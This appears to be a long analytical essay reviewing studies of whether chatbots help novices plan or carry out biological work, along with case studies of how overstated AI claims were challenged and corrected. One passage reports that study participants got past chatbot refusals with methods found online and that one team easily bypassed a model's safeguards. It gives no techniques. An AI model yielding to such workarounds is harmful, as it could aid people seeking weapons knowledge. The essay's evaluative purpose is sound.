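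RAND's teams and OpenAI's students used models that could refuse to answer, so their scores also reflect the models' safeguards. That is the right way to test a company's public product, but it reveals less about models with their safeguards removed, which RAND did not test. Only OpenAI's experts used a version without refusals. They had the largest gain in accuracy, though the study cannot show that the lack of refusals caused it. OpenAI also turned off web browsing and other tools that could have made GPT-4 more useful.

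Finally, both studies scored written answers without having anyone carry them out, which could bias the conclusions in either direction. A better plan might make no difference to someone who fails at the laboratory bench, as LeCun had argued. But a chatbot that adds little to a plan might still help when something goes wrong in practice. A later laboratory trial with novices was better suited to testing for that kind of help.

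Given these limits, "no significant difference" was a fair description of RAND's result, but some of the conclusions drawn from it were too strong. Mouton and colleagues wrote that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond" what language models can assist with. Walsh quotes a stronger claim from RAND's publicity, that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh warns that this may overstate results that were only about planning. Towards the end of the report, Mouton and colleagues are more cautious, writing that their findings "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

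### What remained of the warnings

The two studies weakened the idea that the chatbots of 2023 gave attackers a large advantage over the internet. The MIT exercise had suggested such an advantage without measuring it, and RAND's better-controlled test found no sign of one. RAND's interim report had left the question open. Its final report resolved it, at least for the outputs that the researchers examined, which were troubling to read but told the teams little that they couldn't find elsewhere.

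Some of what Soice and colleagues observed still stands. Chatbots gave non-scientists relevant and potentially dangerous information within an hour, and their safeguards did little to stop it. Two of the three groups got around occasional refusals with methods they had found online, and the third met no refusals. RAND's results do not contradict this, since one of its teams reported that it could easily get around LLM B's safeguards. Developers have reason to fix weak safeguards even before anyone has measured uplift.

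Amodei's modest claim about existing tools also still stands, mostly because neither study tested it directly. It concerned particular production steps that depend on specialist knowledge, while RAND scored whole plans and OpenAI averaged over broad tasks. RAND's reading of the chat logs is some evidence against the claim, and the experts' gain in OpenAI's study is weak evidence for it.

Neither study tested the forecasts. Amodei's forecast of two to three years pointed to the period from July 2025 to July 2026, and an experiment with models from 2023 can't show what later ones would do. Soice and colleagues' prediction depended on scientists first identifying more dangerous viruses, which neither study could address. Mouton and colleagues said that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker, and that the next generation might or might not reach that point.

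Developers have long since replaced all the models in these studies. OpenAI tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the two chatbots RAND used date from that summer. RAND has moved on to different questions. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents on specialised biological tools and found that they could take the first steps in using them, which "could lower expertise barriers". Ella Guest co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 report.

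## The laboratory trial of AI help for biology novices

The planning studies by RAND and OpenAI did not include laboratory work. By early 2025, models had become very good at answering written questions about such work. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Many people expected models this knowledgeable to help untrained people with practical work too.

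In summer 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested that expectation on 153 novices over eight weeks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 5.2% of novices with AI models completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

There were reasons to doubt that a model's test scores would predict how much it helped novices in the laboratory. Experts write benchmark questions in technical terms and include the relevant details, whereas a novice has to notice the problem, describe it to the model and recognise a wrong answer. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by doing, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

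### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited people in the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so "novice" here means a beginner in the laboratory who may know some biology.

All participants first took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants in both groups worked by themselves in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

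Together, the five tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. For safety, the team chose materials that could not be combined to make a dangerous virus.

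The instructions stated a goal but no method. Participants had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

People in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests. The team blocked all known AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search results. Neither group could ask other people for help, but both could read old forum posts.

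Active Site registered its main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. After the trial ended, the team lowered the amount of virus required for success because it had supplied too little DNA for the original target. It made this change before learning which results belonged to which group, so it could not have chosen the threshold to favour one group.

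### Results for each task

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (the risk ratio).

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
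| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

With so few successes, the direction of the main result means little. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture. The difference between the groups there was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), but the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group (p = 0.025).

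That last p-value needs some caution because Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests and did not correct for testing several tasks. Both choices also mattered in OpenAI's planning study. Excluding dropouts can also make randomly assigned groups less comparable, although similar numbers left each group. A modest benefit in cell culture is likely, but this trial alone does not establish it.

Even a large benefit in cell culture could have had little effect on the main result. Only 12 participants with access to AI models completed the cloning task, so at most 12 could have completed the whole core sequence.

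The models' advice was also weakest on cloning. Participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and materials for joining them, and the models often got these choices wrong. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones.

### Progress through the steps and the pooled estimate

Completion rates don't reflect partial progress, so Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at every step except completing molecular cloning, or 21 of 22. Active Site's own summary of the trial gives the figure as 16 of 17.

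A score of 21 out of 22 is less decisive than it looks, because participants must pass the earlier steps of a task to reach the later ones. A group that starts a task in larger numbers will therefore tend to stay ahead throughout. Hong and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for this order. It gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that people with AI were more likely to get further. This is reasonable evidence that the models helped people get started and make progress.

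The team also combined all five tasks into a single estimate. It used a Bayesian model, which treats the effects on different tasks as related and allows for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range. (The upper limit happens to match the one for the core tasks in the table.)

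The same model estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, even though fewer people with AI had completed it, because the estimate also drew on the tasks where the AI group did better. That makes sense if AI helps with all the tasks in a similar way, but the cloning results give some reason to doubt that it does. Hong and colleagues also devised the combined analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they registered in advance.

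The researchers concluded that the models "did not substantially increase" completion but "were associated with a modest performance benefit". The first claim is fair if it means percentage points, since the 95% interval for the difference in core completion runs from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. It is too strong as a claim about ratios, because that interval includes a rise of 6.6 points, which would have doubled the success rate.

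### What the trial could detect

Active Site designed the trial to have 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The tasks proved much harder than expected.

A short calculation shows what a trial of this size could detect from the actual baseline of 6.6%. Suppose the true success rate with AI models is 20%, which is 13.4 percentage points higher. With about 76 people in each group, the standard error of the measured difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

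√[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 76] ≈ 0.054

or 5.4 points. The true difference is therefore about 2.48 standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a measured difference of at least 1.645 standard errors. The true difference exceeds that threshold by about 0.84 standard errors, which gives the measured difference an 80% chance of exceeding it too.

| True success rate with AI models | Chance of a significant result |
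|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 13.2%, double the baseline | 39% |
| 16% | 58% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 27% | 97% |

The trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the models tripled the success rate. Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test because there were so few successes. That test is stricter and would require a true success rate a couple of points above 20%. Active Site would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

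Four of 77 people succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for the true success rate. If the true rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million.

### What forecasters had expected

The 27% figure comes from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The institute asked 77 people, including 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), to predict the trial's results before they were known.

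| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from both results, mainly because they overestimated what beginners could do without AI. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double the rate. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

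The trial is strong evidence against the median forecast of 27% and the gain of 15 percentage points it implied. It does not rule out the relative gain that forecasters expected, because an increase from 12% to 27% is a ratio of 2.25, which is within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Most forecasters had overestimated both the novices and the models, and the trial measured the novices' unaided ability much more precisely than the models' effect.

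The institute also asked how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before the trial results and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them, although Parry and colleagues wrote in their summary that most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly.

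Such a small change is reasonable, because beginners' success in the lab is only one of many things that affect the risk of an outbreak. The forecasters did consider it relevant: if a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%.

Estimates also moved closer together in the second survey. But by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial results, so it's unclear how much of the agreement came from the trial.

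### Large gains on computer-based tasks

In the same month as Active Site's preprint, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a large benefit from models of much the same generation. The study compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Ten participants without a science background alternated between the two conditions. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task under one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

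Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark on which o3 had outscored many experts, novices with AI scored 28% and those without it scored 5%. Experts who used the internet but no AI scored 22%.

The abstract overstates the overall gain as "4.16× more accurate". That figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. The success rate rose from 5% to 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. The gain is still statistically significant and much larger than anything Active Site measured.

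The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the best model scored 61%, compared with 42% for novices who had AI. Many novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answers.

That helps to explain how both studies can be right. Someone taking a computer-based test can submit an answer without understanding it, but a novice in a laboratory still has to carry out the instructions, often over several days, and a mistake at any stage can ruin the result. Benchmark questions are also already well formed, while Active Site's participants had to work out what to ask.

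The control groups also differed. Without AI, the novices in the computer-based study got very few answers right, which left a lot of room for improvement. On one long virology task, where both groups received the key scientific paper, the AI group scored 53% and the control group 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed much of the advantage the models would have given by finding that information. Refusals by some models and a missing part of the instructions make this result less certain.

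Tacit knowledge does not seem to be the whole explanation. Active Site's team had expected cell culture to be difficult because it relies on practical judgement, but more than half the internet group managed it. According to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio analysed the trial's chat transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so some participants would have failed even with excellent laboratory skills.

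### The Los Alamos pilot

People have sometimes cited a smaller laboratory study as evidence that AI does help. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees without laboratory experience who tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

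On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed the experiment. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without it. A chemical test confirmed the protein in three samples from the ChatGPT group and two from the other group.

If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least as large as four against three would still occur about half the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably reduced any difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues correctly called the results "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring", but the results are just as consistent with no uplift. The pilot doesn't contradict Active Site's trial, but it adds little to it.

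Its observations of how people used AI are more informative. In preparatory sessions, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could process video kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. An expert would ignore this advice, but a beginner may waste time looking for the button.

### Objections to the trial

Some critics argue that Active Site studied the wrong people. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, included trained scientists, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence researcher. Someone with partial expertise may need help with only one or two steps, and is better at spotting bad advice. A model could therefore become useful to such people well before it helps beginners.

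This is a good reason not to read the trial as a measure of biological risk in general. The trial is still relevant because it tested a claim about novices, who far outnumber experts. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the evidence for uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed and notes that the effect may depend on what users already know. Active Site found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect on cell culture, but nearly all its participants had very little experience.

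Even experienced researchers seem to get less help from AI in the laboratory than at their desks. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found this difference even though researchers use AI a lot, according to Hall (2026) in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Testing whether AI helps experts with dangerous work would be harder. METR wants researchers to start piloting such studies now, but warns that expert teams are hard to recruit and that success at novel research is hard to define.

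Another objection is that participants used the models poorly. About 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of cells or equipment could have helped a model find the problem. Some people hardly used AI, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

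In Active Site's trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, so a determined attacker who put more effort into learning to use them might not do better either. An estimate of how much AI helps ordinary beginners should also include their difficulty in using it. The trial is less suitable for estimating the most a skilled user could get out of a model, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

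The conditions also differed from those of a real attempt. Active Site made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying the DNA task and not asking anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. But it was harder in that participants could not study the tasks at home or ask anyone for advice, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

The age of the models is a more serious problem. The trial began in June 2025, and the preprint appeared in February 2026. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last two weeks or so, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. METR points out that companies usually release a model within a few days or weeks of training it, whereas a trial like this took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run. It proposes new trials about every six months to check whether the quicker benchmark tests are still a good guide.

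The SecureBio and RAND analysis suggests that the delay matters. It reports that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, citing a 2026 model that recommends the correct DNA fragments and assembly method where a 2025 model got both wrong. If bad advice caused many of the cloning failures, newer models could remove one cause of the low completion rate. It would take another trial to find out, because participants would still have to follow the advice successfully.

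### Current ratings and trials with newer models

In July 2025, while Active Site's trial was still running, OpenAI began treating its most capable models as "High" risk in biology, the level for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the models could give such help.

In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 reaches CB-1, the company's level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Active Site's trial ended more than a year before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, so its null result does not contradict this finding.

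The trial doesn't contradict OpenAI's rating either. A company can give a precautionary rating when it can't rule out the danger, and a trial that could easily miss a doubling of the success rate doesn't rule it out. METR also recommends developing safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building and testing them takes time. But the ratings are the companies' own judgements and don't show that a novice using one of the models has succeeded in a laboratory.

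The AI company Reflection ran a study with newer models for its *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, using either an early version of Beam or a competing model, Kimi K3. Nobody carried out the plans. Reflection wrote that because of the small sample and an outlier, it could "only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

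The sample was too small to support that conclusion, and the study had no control arm. If all the plans had been hopeless, that would be some evidence that the AI did not give a dangerous level of help.

Reflection is also in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published results from a completed laboratory trial with that year's models. After seeing Active Site's results, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in a repeat in 2030.

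## What exposed each error and how long it took

Critics published detailed objections to some overstated AI claims within a day or two, but took months to do so for others. The delay depended mostly on what they needed to check the claim, while the time from objection to correction depended more on who had the power to make the correction.

Two papers about AI's effects on people are useful for comparison, although neither made a capability claim. Both drew a great deal of attention and went unrefuted for months.

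### Two papers on the effects of AI

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT, posted "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", which MIT later disowned. It described a randomised trial of an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 materials researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper reported 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations.

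A computer scientist privately raised doubts about the paper in January 2025, according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*. MIT began a confidential review in early February but told the public nothing until 16 May. In the meantime, the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, cited the paper on 27 March and the European Central Bank cited it on 1 April, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

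The paper did not name the company or release its data, so outsiders could judge only whether the account was plausible. On the day of MIT's statement, a materials scientist gave several reasons to doubt it in a blog post, The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*. Few companies employ so many people to discover materials, and fewer spread them so evenly across metals, polymers and other fields. The paper also used a single scale to measure how similar new materials were to old ones, which would be hard even for a specialist and makes little sense across such different substances. Nearly every result was also clear and statistically significant.

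The blogger, who had seen the press coverage months earlier but had not opened the paper, admitted to having the benefit of hindsight. Most of the paper's early readers were economists, who were less likely to spot problems with the chemistry. *Nature*'s reporters did consult a specialist, Robert Palgrave, who had already criticised GNoME and the A-Lab. According to a discussion on The BS Detector, he questioned the methods but did not doubt that the study was genuine.

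The other paper was a meta-analysis by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University. They combined the results of 51 studies of ChatGPT and learning into one estimate, and reported a large benefit for students' performance (g = 0.867). The statistic g is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.867 means the average student with ChatGPT does better than about 81% of students without it.

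*Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal, published the paper on 6 May 2025. Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, called it flawed and misleading in a blog post less than a month later, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026). The next month, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway reported in *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* that Wang and Fan had copied data wrongly from the original studies, weighted the studies badly and included one that was already retracted. Wang and Fan's own chart of the pooled results implied an effect closer to 0.5, which would put the average ChatGPT user ahead of about 69% of non-users.

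Ingebrigtsen and Lukic corresponded with the authors for two weeks without resolving these problems, so they asked the journal to consider retraction. The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, 351 days after publication. Jacobs reports in *A major study claiming ChatGPT improves student learning has been retracted* that Wang and Fan had not replied to the publisher's letters about the retraction.

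### The cases side by side

The time to challenge runs from a claim's publication to the first detailed public objection. For the two rows on biology, it runs to the first controlled experiment instead, because an objection alone could not show whether AI helped people.

| Claim and date | Time to challenge | Time to correction | Who found the fault | What they needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
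| GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, 3 September 2026 | Same day | None known | ARC Prize | A run with the same harness for every model | Both scores stand |
| 722 mathematical manuscripts, 6 October 2026 | Within 1 day | Within 1 day | OpenAI's auditors or outside experts (accounts differ) | The manuscripts and mathematical expertise | 3 withdrawn, 14 revised |
| GPT-4 scores 100% on MIT's curriculum, 15 June 2023 | 2 days | 9 days | Three MIT students | Released questions and code | Withdrawn |
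| Sakana's code runs 10 to 100 times as fast, 20 February 2025 | Within 4 days | Within 4 days | A Twitter user | Released code | Fault admitted, much smaller gain reported |
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems, October 2025 | Within 8 days | Within 8 days | Thomas Bloom | Knowledge of his own list and the literature | Post deleted, claim narrowed |
| "Claude-led discovery" of an enzyme system, 23 September 2026 | Days | None known | A Copenhagen biologist | His group's unpublished work | Disputed |
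| ChatGPT greatly improves learning, 6 May 2025 | 1 to 2 months | Almost 12 months | Ingebrigtsen and Lukic | The paper and the studies it pooled | Retracted |
| GPT-4 in the top 10% on the bar exam, March 2023 | About 8 weeks | None known | Martínez | Score statistics for other groups | Disputed |
| A-Lab made 41 novel compounds, November 2023 | Just over 3 months | Almost 26 months | Leeman and colleagues | Published X-ray patterns and knowledge of crystals | Count cut to 36, "novel" removed from the title |
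| GNoME's 381,000 stable crystals, 29 November 2023 | Just over 4 months | None known | Cheetham and Seshadri | Released structures and knowledge of crystals | Disputed |
| AI tool raises materials discovery by 44%, November 2024 | Under 6 months (about 2 in private) | None by the author when MIT disowned it | A computer scientist, then MIT | Expert suspicion, then a confidential review | Disowned |
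| Chatbots can help non-scientists towards a pandemic virus, June 2023 | About 7 months | None known | RAND and OpenAI | Randomised planning studies | Weakened |
| Models that answer laboratory questions well will help novices do the work, early 2025 | About a year | Not applicable (a general expectation) | Active Site | A laboratory trial with 153 people | Weakened for mid-2025 models, open for later ones |

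The exact date for GNoME comes from the reference list of *AI4X Roadmap* (2025). The exact date of Weil's post about the Erdős problems is less certain, so the table counts from Bubeck's earlier, accurate post. Weil's claim therefore lasted at most eight days.

### What critics had to do

The quickest challenges came from people who did not have to collect new data or ask the claimants for anything. A stranger found the exploit in code that Sakana had released. Bloom already knew what "open" meant on his own website. The MIT students needed only a laptop and the files that Zhang and colleagues had put online.

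Re-analysing published measurements took weeks to months. To assess the A-Lab, Leeman and colleagues had to go through 43 compounds one at a time and search decades of chemistry literature for earlier reports of each. Those times also include writing and, in some cases, waiting for a journal. Chemists had doubted the A-Lab's results almost immediately, so the three months reflect how long it took to document those doubts.

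Few people can do this kind of work. Palgrave appears in all three disputes over materials, and the blogger behind The BS Detector, who criticized the MIT preprint, found that Palgrave had posted similar criticisms. When a field depends on a handful of critics, their other commitments may explain some of the delay.

Controlled experiments were the slowest way to expose errors. RAND's teams needed seven weeks to write their attack plans, and recruiting them and scoring the plans took longer still. Active Site's laboratory trial took so long that AI companies had released newer models before it produced results. Finding a wrong line of code avoids this problem, because the line is still wrong after newer models are released.

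Errors can take a long time to find even when the evidence is available, because somebody also needs a reason to look. The problems in SWE-bench Verified came from public software projects, but OpenAI published its audit more than a year after creating the set. It investigated when scores stopped rising. By contrast, a perfect score on questions that included unanswerable ones was suspicious from the start.

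In 2023, researchers found data leakage in an oncology paper that *Nature* had published in 2020. By then the paper had more than 600 citations, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

If the claimant keeps the evidence secret, knowledgeable critics may be unable to confirm their suspicions. Critics of the MIT preprint could say that such a company was unlikely to exist, but only the university could question the author and demand records. Similarly, the biologist who disputes Anthropic's enzyme discovery can show what his group knew, but he can't inspect Claude's training data.

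### Fame, concessions and arguments over words

Fame explains little of the difference in how quickly the errors were exposed, because nearly all these claims were famous. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Atlantic* and *Nature* had all covered the MIT preprint, but a detailed objection took almost six months to become public. Sakana's claim concerned specialised software that most people have never heard of, and its error was exposed within four days.

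Fame may still determine whether anyone examines a claim. The materials scientist who criticised the MIT preprint suspected that it would have passed peer review if it had attracted less attention. Testing this would require comparing famous claims with obscure ones, but people rarely notice errors in obscure claims.

A claimant's willingness to admit a mistake helps explain how quickly a claim is corrected. It can't explain how long a challenge takes to appear, since critics usually publish before they know how the claimant will respond. Sakana and OpenAI's staff conceded and corrected the record within days. DeepMind rejected the criticism of GNoME and has not changed its total.

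The Berkeley group soon admitted weaknesses in the A-Lab's analysis, but *Nature* didn't publish a correction until 22 months after the detailed critique. Wang and Fan's journal retracted their paper even though they apparently conceded nothing.

Where the claim appeared explains these two cases better. People can delete their own posts, and a company can replace a file in its own repository, as OpenAI did with its mathematical manuscripts. Before a journal corrects an article, its editors must assess the complaint, hear from the authors, and sometimes find new reviewers. Journals also publish the claims that are hardest to check, such as the A-Lab's, so difficulty could still be the underlying cause.

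The ChatGPT meta-analysis helps separate the two explanations. Critics found serious errors in it within a couple of months, including one visible in the paper's own chart, but the retraction took about ten months more. Most of that delay must have come from the correction process rather than the difficulty of finding the errors.

Disagreements about words usually last longer than disagreements about facts. Critics of GPT-4's bar exam result were partly questioning what counts as a typical test taker, and critics of GNoME were partly questioning what counts as a new material. No measurement can settle either question. The Erdős dispute was partly over the word "found", but it ended within days because Bloom could point to existing papers. The A-Lab dispute involved both kinds of disagreement, and its correction addressed both.

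With only 13 cases and several overlapping explanations, it is impossible to measure exactly how much each one contributes. The evidence best suggests that the work needed to check a claim explains most of the time before it is challenged, and that the time to correction depends mainly on whether the claimants agree and whether they can change the record themselves.

### What people went on citing

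The meta-analysis had gathered 504 citations by the time of its retraction, including 262 in Springer Nature's own journals, and had reached about half a million readers. After an informal check, a blogger wrote in flyingpenguin's *Integrity Breach* that those 262 citations still looked live. Papers that rely on the retracted study for an estimate of ChatGPT's benefits need correcting, though those that cite it only in passing may not.

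News of the retraction spread less widely than the original claim. Riedman Report's *Retracted study claimed ChatGPT helps students learn* calls the retraction "barely a whisper", and its writer, who follows AI in education closely, did not learn of it for a week. In August 2026, almost four months after the retraction, a page on the Human Progress website still presented the g = 0.867 result without a warning. The page also wrongly credited the finding to *Nature*, a more prestigious journal from the same publisher.

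A figure from the disowned MIT preprint may still be circulating without its source. In January 2026, *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reported that researchers with AI were making "44% more material discoveries". The article credited this number to Cypris, a research company, and named no study. The preprint gave the same number for the same outcome, so it is the likely source, but the article alone isn't proof. When a figure is repeated without its source, readers can't easily find out that the source has been discredited.

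Reviews also repeat claims that are still disputed, without mentioning the dispute. *AI4Research* (2025), a survey of AI in science, credits the A-Lab with identifying "41 novel inorganic materials within 17 days". The survey came out 16 months after the detailed critique, though six months before *Nature*'s correction. *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (January 2026), a review, repeats DeepMind's comparison of GNoME with 800 years of discovery, but it calls the materials "predicted", which is more accurate than some of DeepMind's publicity.

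Citing a paper does not always mean believing it. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) cites both the A-Lab paper and its critique, so readers can at least find both sides. Some websites also update their records. Cassyni, which hosts academic seminars, now lists a talk on the MIT preprint as *(WITHDRAWN) Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* and links to MIT's statement.

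This kind of persistence also occurs outside AI. In 2019, researchers alerted journals to 172 papers with signs of misconduct or unreliable data. The researchers later compared the papers that received an editorial notice with those that did not, and found that notices made no difference to citations, according to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*.

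A retraction or withdrawal notice may not explain what was wrong. The retraction notice for the meta-analysis mentioned "concerns regarding discrepancies" but no specific faults, GovTech reported. The withdrawal note for the GPT-4 preprint gave only a missing permission as the reason. OpenAI was more specific about its three withdrawn manuscripts, each of which now carries a note explaining the gap in the proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

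### What a list of failures leaves out

We can't tell how often AI claims fail from 13 disputed ones without knowing how many prominent claims companies and researchers made over the same period. If they made 50, 13 would be about a quarter of them, but if they made 5,000, it would be about one in 400. Claims that survive scrutiny rarely produce a news story, so a search for failures will not find them.

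The list also makes corrections look faster than they are. All three claims from September and October 2026 drew objections within days, but any error in them that takes a year to find will not be found until late 2027.

Suppose that researchers make 100 errors a year, and that half take a week to expose and half take two years. After three years, critics would have exposed about 150 quick errors but only the 50 slow ones from the first year, leaving 100 slow errors unexposed. Quick errors would make up three-quarters of the known cases, although they are only half of all errors.

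Some errors may never be found because there is too much to check. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found it overwhelming just to read the summaries of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, which run to about 40 pages.

Two independent searches of the same material could give a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the first reviewer's errors, so their 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be 30. Together the reviewers have found 25, leaving about 5. The estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same difficult errors.

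Counting these errors systematically means searching a body of research rather than listing scandals. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), which predates ChatGPT, collected evidence of data leakage in studies that used machine learning to make predictions. Most of the models were not chatbots, but the fault was the same one that spoiled the GPT-4 test at MIT.

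*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* brought together reviews from many disciplines, sorted leakage errors into types, and examined some studies' code in depth. This first version counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), lowered the count to 294 papers.

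That count shows that leakage affected many fields. It does not give a failure rate for machine learning as a whole, because Kapoor and Narayanan gathered fields where someone had already found leakage. The benchmark review by Bean and colleagues is closer to a proper sample, because it included benchmarks whether or not anyone had complained about them. However, a weakness in a benchmark does not mean every claim based on it is wrong.

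*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, a preprint by František Bartoš and colleagues, re-examined 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses for publication bias, which arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. After adjusting for it, they estimated an average effect of 0.196, about a third of the unadjusted figure. An effect of that size would put the average student with AI ahead of about 58% of students without it, compared with the 81% implied by the retracted paper.

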